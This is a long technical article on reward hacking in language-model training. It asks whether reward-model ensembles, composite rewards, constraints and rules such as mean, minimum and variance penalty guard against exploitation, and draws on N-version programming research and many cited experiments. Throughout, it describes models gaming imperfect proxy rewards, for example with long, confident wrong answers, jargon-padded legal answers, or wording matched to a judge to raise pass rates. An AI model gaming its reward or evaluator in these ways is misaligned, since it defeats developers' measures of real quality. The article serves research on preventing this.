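# Redundant Rewards: Ensembles, Composite Rewards and Constraints as Protection Against Exploitation

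## Proxy rewards, exploitation and the ways to add components

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is easy to choose in chess, where a win counts for more than a draw. Nobody has a formula for scoring an answer to a medical question or a summary of a contract this way. The quality that developers of language models want from an output is its *target quality*. They can rarely observe it directly, so they train the model to maximize a substitute score, called a *proxy reward*.

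The proxy reward and the target quality agree on most ordinary outputs but disagree on others. For example, a long, confident, wrong answer may score better than a short correct one. The outputs that a reward scores highly although their target quality is low form its *exploit set*, and optimization tends to produce these outputs. The system does not have to be looking for flaws in the reward for this to happen. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a procedure that merely keeps high-scoring outputs can concentrate probability on the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call the result reward hacking and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

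One response to exploitation is to build the reward from several *components*. A component can be a learned model, a hand-written rule, a program, or a language model acting as a judge. Several models can score the same answer, or each component can check a different aspect of it, in the hope that an output that exploits one component will not exploit the rest. Whether this works depends on how rewards are made and how they fail.

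### Training and using a reward model

The standard proxy reward for open-ended language tasks is a *reward model*, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. To train it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a judgement of which answer is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

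P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Training doesn't fix the zero point, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, but two models need their zero points aligned before one can take the lower of their scores.

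Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it can return only answers the model would sometimes have produced anyway, and its chance of returning a rare exploit depends on how often that exploit appears in n answers. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the weights, so answers that were once extremely rare can become common.

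Developers usually hold this drift in check with a *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far the trained system's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows large when the new system favours answers that the old one hardly ever gave. The penalty enters the reward directly:

reward = r(answer) − λ · KL(trained system ‖ starting system),

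where λ sets the price of drift. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a term as of 2026. Best-of-n has a limit built in, because its KL divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. At n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and at n = 60,000 to only about 10.

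### Overoptimization

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a three-answer example small enough to check by hand. A language model gives answer 1 or answer 2 with probability 0.49 each, and answer 3 with probability 0.02. Their target qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with a spurious feature that answer 3 has in abundance, and its scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the two common answers the proxy gets the order right. Draw two answers at random and the chance that answer 3 is among them is under 4%, so a test on ordinary pairs would make this proxy look excellent. A short calculation from the same figures shows what best-of-n does with it:

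| n | Average proxy reward | Average target quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality peaks at n = 4, when answer 1 usually appears among the draws and answer 3 rarely does. By n = 19, the user would be better off with a single random answer. *Overoptimization* is the stage after the peak, when the proxy reward keeps rising while target quality falls.

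Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, judged by the same metric. In overoptimization, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, the system does improve on the metric, but the metric is an imperfect measure of the goal. Exploitation can also occur without any fall in quality. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an automated judge's pass rate for a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

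Plotting such a curve for a real system requires measuring target quality at every point, and collecting that many human judgements costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, a setup that later experiments on ensembles used as a template. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

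The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α governs the early improvement and β governs the decline. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the evidence for it extends beyond the data used to choose it.

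Their analysis also separates two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimization improves the gold score by less than the proxy score suggests, but never lowers it. The fall they observed must therefore have another cause, and they point mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, for which a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

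Lambert holds that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues did not find this in their 2022 experiments. In those experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the system had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They add that this result may be sensitive to training settings, so it would be rash to treat it as settled.

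The gold-model method cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, and counts them as quality instead. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that their findings might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. The method also misses cases in which human labellers choose an answer that only appears to match what they want.

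The pattern seen in GPT-3 models, which are small and old by present standards, also appears in newer ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, each with a list of criteria for a cheap judge (GPT-4o mini) to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, served as the gold standard but was too expensive to grade every training answer, so it was used only at intervals. On a benchmark outside the training data, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in the gold judge could not explain the decline, because it would only shift the whole curve up or down. A bias that changed during training could, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the cheap judge was over-crediting.

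A model may exploit its proxy reward even when the KL divergence is small. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, all at a KL divergence below 0.01. Three checkpoints and 84 questions are thin evidence, but on a larger held-out pool of 320 questions the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

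Recent surveys treat the problem as general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of it from reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, and direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but they often lose that lead once a system trains against them.

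Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always reduce target quality eventually, although Wang and colleagues call this decline a structural guarantee. In Wahi's counterexample, the proxy equals target quality plus a constant, so it gives every output the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, and selecting on it does no harm. The risk depends on whether a reward's errors favour outputs that optimization can reach. If they do, changing the reward's composition might help.

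### Four devices

A *reward-model ensemble* is a set of learned components that all estimate the same target quality, such as five reward models that each score helpfulness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists ensembles as a common practical way to bring uncertainty into a reward. Because the models estimate the same quality, a wide spread in their scores for one answer means that at least some of them are wrong, provided the scores are on the same scale.

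A *composite reward* combines components that measure different aspects of quality. The reward for a mathematics tutor might give 0.6 for a correct final answer, 0.2 for the required format and 0.2 for reasonable length. Differences among these scores don't indicate an error, since an answer can be correct but badly laid out. The medical reward in Yang and colleagues' experiments was also composite, calculated as the weighted fraction of criteria that the answer satisfied. In such sums, a high score on one component can offset a low score on another, sometimes undesirably. For example, a wrong answer from the tutor still earns 0.4 if it has the required format and a reasonable length.

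*Constraints* hold each component to a limit. The same tutor might have to reach minimum scores for correctness and format while staying under 300 words. Cutting an answer from 250 words to 50 then earns nothing extra, and good formatting can't make up for a wrong result.

A reward with several components needs an *aggregation rule*, a function that turns their scores into one number. *Worst-case aggregation* uses the lowest score. Suppose five helpfulness models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3, and a plain answer 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.7. The padded answer wins on the average, 0.75 to 0.70, but the plain answer wins on the lowest score, 0.65 to 0.30. One model's low score is enough to block the padded answer. If the fifth model had scored it as highly as the other four did, it would have won under both rules.

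A designer can use all of these at once. For example, the tutor's correctness score could be the lowest of three graders' scores and be combined with a format score in a weighted sum, under a cap on length. Published methods already mix such devices. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that combines minimum-based credit from a model that scores individual reasoning steps with a small share of exactly checkable reward. PURE takes the minimum over the steps of one solution, not over rival models, but the idea is related because in both cases a single bad score can lower the result.

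A composite reward can contain a small ensemble by accident, because a long list of criteria may state one requirement several times in different words. This repetition caused a problem for Yang and colleagues, who remove criteria at random during training so that no shortcut is rewarded at every step. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has an independent one-in-two chance of removal, the requirement disappears entirely only one time in eight.

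A single simple reward is easier to inspect than an ensemble or a composite. Anyone can read a rule that rewards a correct final answer, list what it leaves out, and guess where the exploits lie. Wang and colleagues argue that reducing a complicated aim to one number loses distinctions, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and that richer rewards narrow such loopholes. Yet every added component is another imperfect scorer that can be exploited in its own way, and the rule that combines them can also be flawed. Five models trained on the same comparisons may all have the same blind spot. It is unclear whether adding redundant components closes the gaps in a simple reward or mostly opens new ones that are harder to see.

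## The argument for redundancy and its premises

Engineers duplicate aircraft computers and reactor controls because two devices rarely break at the same moment. The case for redundant rewards applies this reasoning to scoring errors. An output *fools* a component when it belongs to that component's exploit set, and an output that fools one component seems unlikely to fool them all. For redundancy to protect a reward, five premises have to hold:

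1. Each component has an exploit set, so no single component is safe to optimize alone.
2. The exploit sets overlap little.
3. The aggregation rule gives a high score only when the components agree.
4. Optimization does not reach the outputs that fool every component.
5. The rule rejects few good outputs in exchange.

### Every component has an exploit set

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A policy is a system's whole rule for choosing outputs. Two rewards are *unhackable* with respect to each other if no switch between policies raises the average score on one while lowering it on the other. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if it is useless because it gives every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026)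 restates the theorem along with an exception. For a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, some useful proxy differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not how harmful it is or whether training would find it. Some components, such as a program that checks for checkmate, also have exploit sets that are close to empty. If one exact check covers everything the designer wants, further components add only their own errors, so redundancy makes sense only where no such check exists.

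### What the aggregation rule does to the exploit sets

Suppose that a score of t or more counts as high. If the combined reward is the minimum of the component scores, an output reaches t only if every component scores it at t or above. The exploit set of the combined reward is then the intersection of the components' exploit sets. Adding a component can shrink this intersection but can't enlarge it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) likewise state that worst-case aggregation prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member of the ensemble does not overestimate the true reward.

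If all components reach t, their average does too, and if the average reaches t, at least one component must have reached it. The exploit set of an average therefore lies between the intersection and the union of the components' exploit sets, and its size depends on how large a single error can be. Suppose t is 1 and four components give a bad answer 0. If a fifth gives it 6, the average is 1.2 and the answer counts as good. Learned reward models usually have no maximum score, so one of them can outweigh the rest in this way, and every new component with large errors of its own moves the exploit set closer to the union. Capping the scores moves it back towards the intersection. With a maximum of 1 and t at 0.9, the other four would have to average at least 0.875 even if the fifth gave the maximum score.

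A weighted sum of different qualities gives even weaker protection, because an output can earn a high total without exploiting a flaw in any component. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics reward whose total rose while accuracy fell, because short, well-formatted wrong answers earned the points for format and length.

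*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best evidence that the rule for combining criteria itself matters, because its experiments changed only that rule. Training a model on a weighted sum of medical criteria made its answers less appropriate, as measured against separate criteria that physicians had written. When the same criteria were grouped and an answer earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, the model recovered only about a third of the loss.

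### The case for a simple reward

Each term added to a reward can also be exploited. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise this general objection in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and add that sparse rewards, such as a single mark for a correct final answer, are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

Optimization can exploit a single weakness in a composite reward, so the designer has to find them all. The designer must also weigh the terms against one another. Five terms make ten pairs, and the weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another in each pair. A wrong trade-off can be exploited even if all five terms are accurate. Training also tends to find the easiest rewards first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a tool-using agent on a five-term sum, says the agent neglected correctness because each component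 was rewarded independently and looking like a good agent was often easier than being right. A single reward for the right answer has no such trade-offs to get wrong. It also leaves room for solutions that nobody thought to prescribe, such as "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo.

Simple rewards also have drawbacks. A system rewarded only for its final answers can reach correct ones through faulty reasoning, and it learns slowly when it rarely succeeds. When an output can't be marked exactly, as with a summary of a contract, the designer has to choose between one imperfect scorer and several.

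The new-surface objection is much weaker against an ensemble that takes the minimum of its components' scores, because adding a component can't enlarge the set of outputs that every component scores above a fixed mark. But best-of-n returns only the top-scoring output, so a new component can still do harm by underrating good outputs. Suppose two components both give a good answer 0.8 and a bad one 0.6, so the minimum picks the good answer. If a third component gives the good answer 0.3 and the bad one 0.6, the bad answer wins, although its own score has not changed.

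### How much depends on overlap

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five components is fooled by 1% of a language model's outputs. If the errors are independent, the share of outputs that fool all five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. A best-of-1,000 procedure would draw such an output about once in 10 million runs.

Now suppose that 0.1% of outputs fool all five components, and that the remaining errors are independent. Each component still has an error rate of 1%, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared errors. Yet the chance that 1,000 draws include at least one shared exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is just under 10% for 100 draws and over 99% for 5,000. The user receives the exploit only if it outscores the good answers in the batch, but no component will penalize it.

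Testing the components in pairs would expose the problem sooner. If failures were independent, one output in 10,000 would fool any given pair, but with the shared 0.1%, about 11 in 10,000 would. No feasible test could confirm the figure of one in 10 billion, because that would take tens of billions of labelled outputs. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

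### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested that assumption long before reward models came into use. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they did in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

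Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

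Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Five or more failed together on 119 cases, though even one such case would be very unlikely under independence.

Versions from both campuses shared these failures, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use.

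They also limited their conclusion to the one small program they studied, and held that N-version programming might still work, though less well than it would if versions failed independently. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independent work can lead to dependent failures. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

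P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The independence assumption supplies only the first term. The variance disappears only if θ is the same for every input, that is, if no input is harder than any other. Inputs that are hard for everyone are enough to make programmers' failures coincide, even if the programmers never copied from one another or shared a teacher.

The same formula applies to the five components, with θ(x) as the share of possible scorers that output x fools. θ is 1 on the shared 0.1% of outputs, which fool every scorer, and about 0.009 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01, so if the scorers were independent, 1 output in 10,000 would fool a given pair. The variance of θ adds almost 10 more per 10,000.

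Eckhardt and Lee had little data, so they analyzed hypothetical populations of programmers. In one, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model this takes seventeen versions. Adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of all programmers fail, and in one of their examples seven versions do better than any larger number.

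AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, the researchers would have expected joint failures on 115 of a million cases, but they observed 429. Redundancy still helped, because majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one of the three programs, but not those that two shared. The most frequent shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

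*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when the same model had written all five. Failures also coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary tests, with similarity scores of 3.39 and 2.04, which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for every model. However, the number of tests could explain much of this difference. The score grows roughly with the square root of that number, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. That alone would raise the score by a factor of about 1.5, compared with the observed factor of 1.7.

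These figures don't carry over directly to rewards, because scoring an answer is a different task from computing a launch decision. But the mechanism probably still applies, since a fluent, confident, wrong answer is hard for many scorers to judge. Gao and colleagues' warning that reward models correlate substantially also supports this.

### Whether optimization reaches the overlap

A shared exploit does no harm if the system never produces it. As Wahi argues, whether an optimizer finds an exploit depends on which behaviours it can reach and how effectively it searches them. Best-of-1,000 sampling, for example, will almost never find an exploit that makes up one output in 10 billion.

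Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. Training with a KL penalty of weight λ, if fully optimized, multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the output's reward. If an exploit scores 23λ higher than every alternative, its odds rise by a factor of about 10 billion. An exploit that started with a probability of one in 10 billion would then make up roughly half of the system's outputs.

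Real training falls short of this ideal because it reinforces only outputs that the system samples, and it would almost never sample one so rare. Training can still reach such an output gradually if partial exploits earn partial rewards. They do when the component scores are summed, because fooling one more component always adds that component's points. When each component is pass-or-fail and all must pass, partial exploits earn very little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives that, when criteria succeed independently, the gain from satisfying one of them more often is its group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the others in the group are satisfied. If a system's outputs fool each of four components 10% of the time, the gain from fooling a fifth more often is one ten-thousandth of the weight. Taking the minimum of five graded scores gives less protection, because raising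 the lowest score always increases the reward a little.

A measured overlap can also mislead, because optimization does not sample outputs at random. Once the rule stops rewarding outputs that fool only some of the components, shared exploits are the easiest way left to score highly, and training pushes towards them. A low overlap among ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that the overlap will be low after training.

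### Good outputs that the rule rejects

Suppose each of five components wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good outputs. If these mistakes are independent, taking the minimum score rejects 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of good outputs. With ten components, the loss is 40%. If all the components made the same mistakes, the loss would stay at 5%. So the independence that keeps shared exploits rare also increases the number of good outputs lost.

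How much this matters depends on how many of the drafts are good. If most of 1,000 drafts are good, the user won't notice losing a quarter of the good ones, but if a hard problem yields only one good answer in 1,000 drafts, there is a 23% chance of losing it.

Coste and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case aggregation can reduce performance because it is so conservative. The protection they describe is also narrower than their wording suggests. If one member never overestimates, the minimum never exceeds the target quality, so a high score guarantees a good output. But optimizing the minimum can still lower quality. Suppose one answer has quality 0.9, but one member scores it at 0.4 while the others score it correctly. A second answer has quality 0.6, and every member scores it correctly. No member overestimates either answer, yet the worse answer gets the higher minimum score, 0.6 rather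 than 0.4.

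## Mean, median, minimum and variance penalty

Taking the minimum guards against a single fooled component but rejects some good answers. Other aggregation rules strike this balance differently. Suppose k reward models give one answer the scores r₁ to r_k. The usual rules are:

- mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- median: the middle score once the scores are in order
- minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- variance penalty: mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average of (r_i − mean)²

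The weight λ controls how much disagreement lowers the reward. The KL penalty has its own weight, written β from here on. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) instead. This makes λ easier to set, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the standard deviation by 10 but the variance by 100.

Suppose five models score an honest answer A at 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. They score answer B, which exploits a flaw in only the fifth model, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0. B has the higher mean, 1.16 to 0.96, because the fifth score adds 1.0 to its average. A has the higher median and minimum. The variance is 0.01 for A and 3.69 for B, so A also scores higher under the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, as it does at any λ above about 0.054.

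The table shows what happens if B fools more of the models, each of which then gives it 5.0.

| | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B fools one model | 1.16 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| B fools two | 2.12 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.65 |
| B fools three | 3.10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| B fools four | 4.04 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 2.20 |

The median fails once three models are fooled, and the variance penalty fails once four are. The variance is almost the same with four fooled models as with one, but the mean is nearly 3 points higher. The minimum works as long as one model scores B correctly.

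The variance penalty can also push the combined reward below every individual model's score. In the second row, B gets −0.69, although no model scored it below 0.1. Raising one model's score increases both the mean and the penalty, and the penalty grows faster once that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point at λ = 0.5. If all five models score an answer at 1.0, the combined reward is 1.0, but if the fifth model gives it 5.0 instead, the combined reward falls to 0.52. This helps against exploits, but it also heavily penalizes a good answer that one model happens to overrate.

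### A formula that contains three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one expression. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight among the models' scores to make the average as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The average that results, with the payment added, is

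reward = −β · log( (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k ).

When β is very large, the adversary moves almost no weight, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula expands to mean − variance/(2β) plus further terms. The variance penalty keeps only the first two terms, with λ = 1/(2β). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the further terms are zero and the variance penalty equals the full formula.

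B's scores are far from normal. At β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.95 for A and 0.42 for B. The adversary cuts the weight on B's fifth score from 20% to 0.2%. No reweighting of B's five scores could produce an average below 0.1, so the −0.69 from the variance penalty is an artifact of the approximation.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, which would fix λ without tuning. This default probably does not suit real training runs. At a KL weight of 0.01, it gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal. They also note that estimating the variance from five models gives a relative error of √(2/(5 − 1)), or about 71%. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles,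 because the further terms in the expansion are even harder to estimate.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

All of these rules except the mean need the models' zero points to be aligned, but preference training does not determine those zero points. Each training pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so the constant a model adds to its scores can even differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that medians and minimums are meaningless if the models in an ensemble have different constants.

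Suppose the fifth model in the example scores every answer to this prompt 6 points lower. It still rates B 4.2 points above A, so its predictions about which answer a judge would prefer don't change. But its scores, −5.2 for A and −1.0 for B, are now the lowest that each answer receives, so B wins on the minimum. B also wins under the variance penalty, with −0.16 to A's −3.32, because the models now appear to disagree more about A. The gap between the two means is still 0.20.

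The median happens to still work after this shift, but it would fail if several models had larger shifts. If the five models' zero points were far enough apart, one model would always supply the median and another would always supply the minimum, so either method would use only one of the five models' scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + η · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))².

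The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. If a model scores a pair 7 and 5, changing the scores to 1 and −1 leaves the first part unchanged and reduces the second from 144η to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01. Every model in the ensemble then tends to centre its scores for each training pair on zero, which gives the models a shared baseline.

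As a side effect, two excellent answers get the same midpoint as two poor ones, so scores for different prompts are hard to compare. This does not matter for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as "supported by the source" or "not supported", have no free constant and don't need the extra term.

A developer could instead standardize the scores by subtracting each model's average and dividing by its spread, both measured on held-out data. This corrects the models' overall levels, but Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it does not automatically remove the offsets on individual prompts. Those offsets then count as disagreement.

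### The 2023 experiments on small models

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in what they describe as the first study of ensembles as protection against overoptimization in language models. They applied Gao and colleagues' gold-model method to open models from the Pythia family. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, all very small by present standards. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard.

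The language model wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues then flipped 25% of these labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the full data because models trained on less of it performed worse. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

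They tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU-hours. With clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

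Win rates are easier to interpret than percentages of a reward-model score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single model's choice 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Although the mean had begun to overoptimize, it was at most 0.5 percentage points behind the two cautious rules at the end of the test.

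The rules differed more under reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the win rate was 50.8% for the mean, no better than a single model, against 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. The mean seems to have done worse because the system trained on it moved towards answers that some reward models overrated. With noisy labels, training on the mean increased the variance among the members' scores about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%.

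Neither cautious rule eliminated overoptimization under PPO by itself. Each also needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble therefore let the system move further from its starting point, but the developer still had to limit that movement.

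Increasing an ensemble from three members to four clearly improved it, but adding a fifth helped little. Validation loss did not show which individual reward models were safe to optimize. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did, so picking the model with the lowest loss would not have avoided the problem.

The sample answers have flaws that the gold score missed. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the system trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The systems trained with the cautious rules avoided this repetition, but one put the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70. The label noise may also have been easier to handle than real annotators' mistakes, because it consisted of random flips, whereas people can err in a consistent direction, for example by favouring longer answers.

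### The cost of caution

The minimum did less well when Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data. They found it "inferior to the alternatives" overall. In one comparison, reward models with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the unoptimized system. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 88.3% with the minimum of five and 90.0% with their mean. In dialogue, with 32 candidates, the figures were 77.9%, 79.2% and 81.6%. The minimum slightly outperformed the mean only in summarization with smaller reward models.

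These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, so exploits were much less likely to appear than in best-of-12,500. With fewer exploits to block, taking the minimum helps less, but it still rejects good answers.

How many good answers the minimum rejects depends on how the models' errors are distributed. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, their lowest score is on average 1.16s below the quality they are estimating. With ten models the shortfall is 1.54s, so enlarging the ensemble makes the minimum more pessimistic, while the mean becomes more accurate. Models usually disagree more about unusual answers, so the minimum lowers the scores of those answers more, whereas a uniform shortfall would leave the ranking unchanged.

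Suppose five models score two answers. The routine answer has a quality of 1.0, and the models' errors on it have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other answer is unusual but better, with a quality of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The expected minimum is 0.88 for the routine answer and 0.80 for the unusual one, so the worse answer scores higher on average. The variance penalty at λ = 0.5 gives about 1.00 and 1.36, which ranks them correctly. This penalty deducts less than the minimum does when the standard deviation is below about 2.9, and more when it is above that. It therefore deducts little for ordinary disagreement and a lot for extreme cases such as B.

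In practice, the variance penalty has a mixed record too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new method. In all four summarization settings, it did worse than training on a single reward model with no variance penalty. With the smallest language model, it won 6.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 21.0% for the single reward model. It did better than the single reward model in both settings that used AlpacaFarm, the instruction data on which Coste and colleagues had tested it. The ensemble was at some disadvantage because it had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, but larger members did not help in the worst setting.

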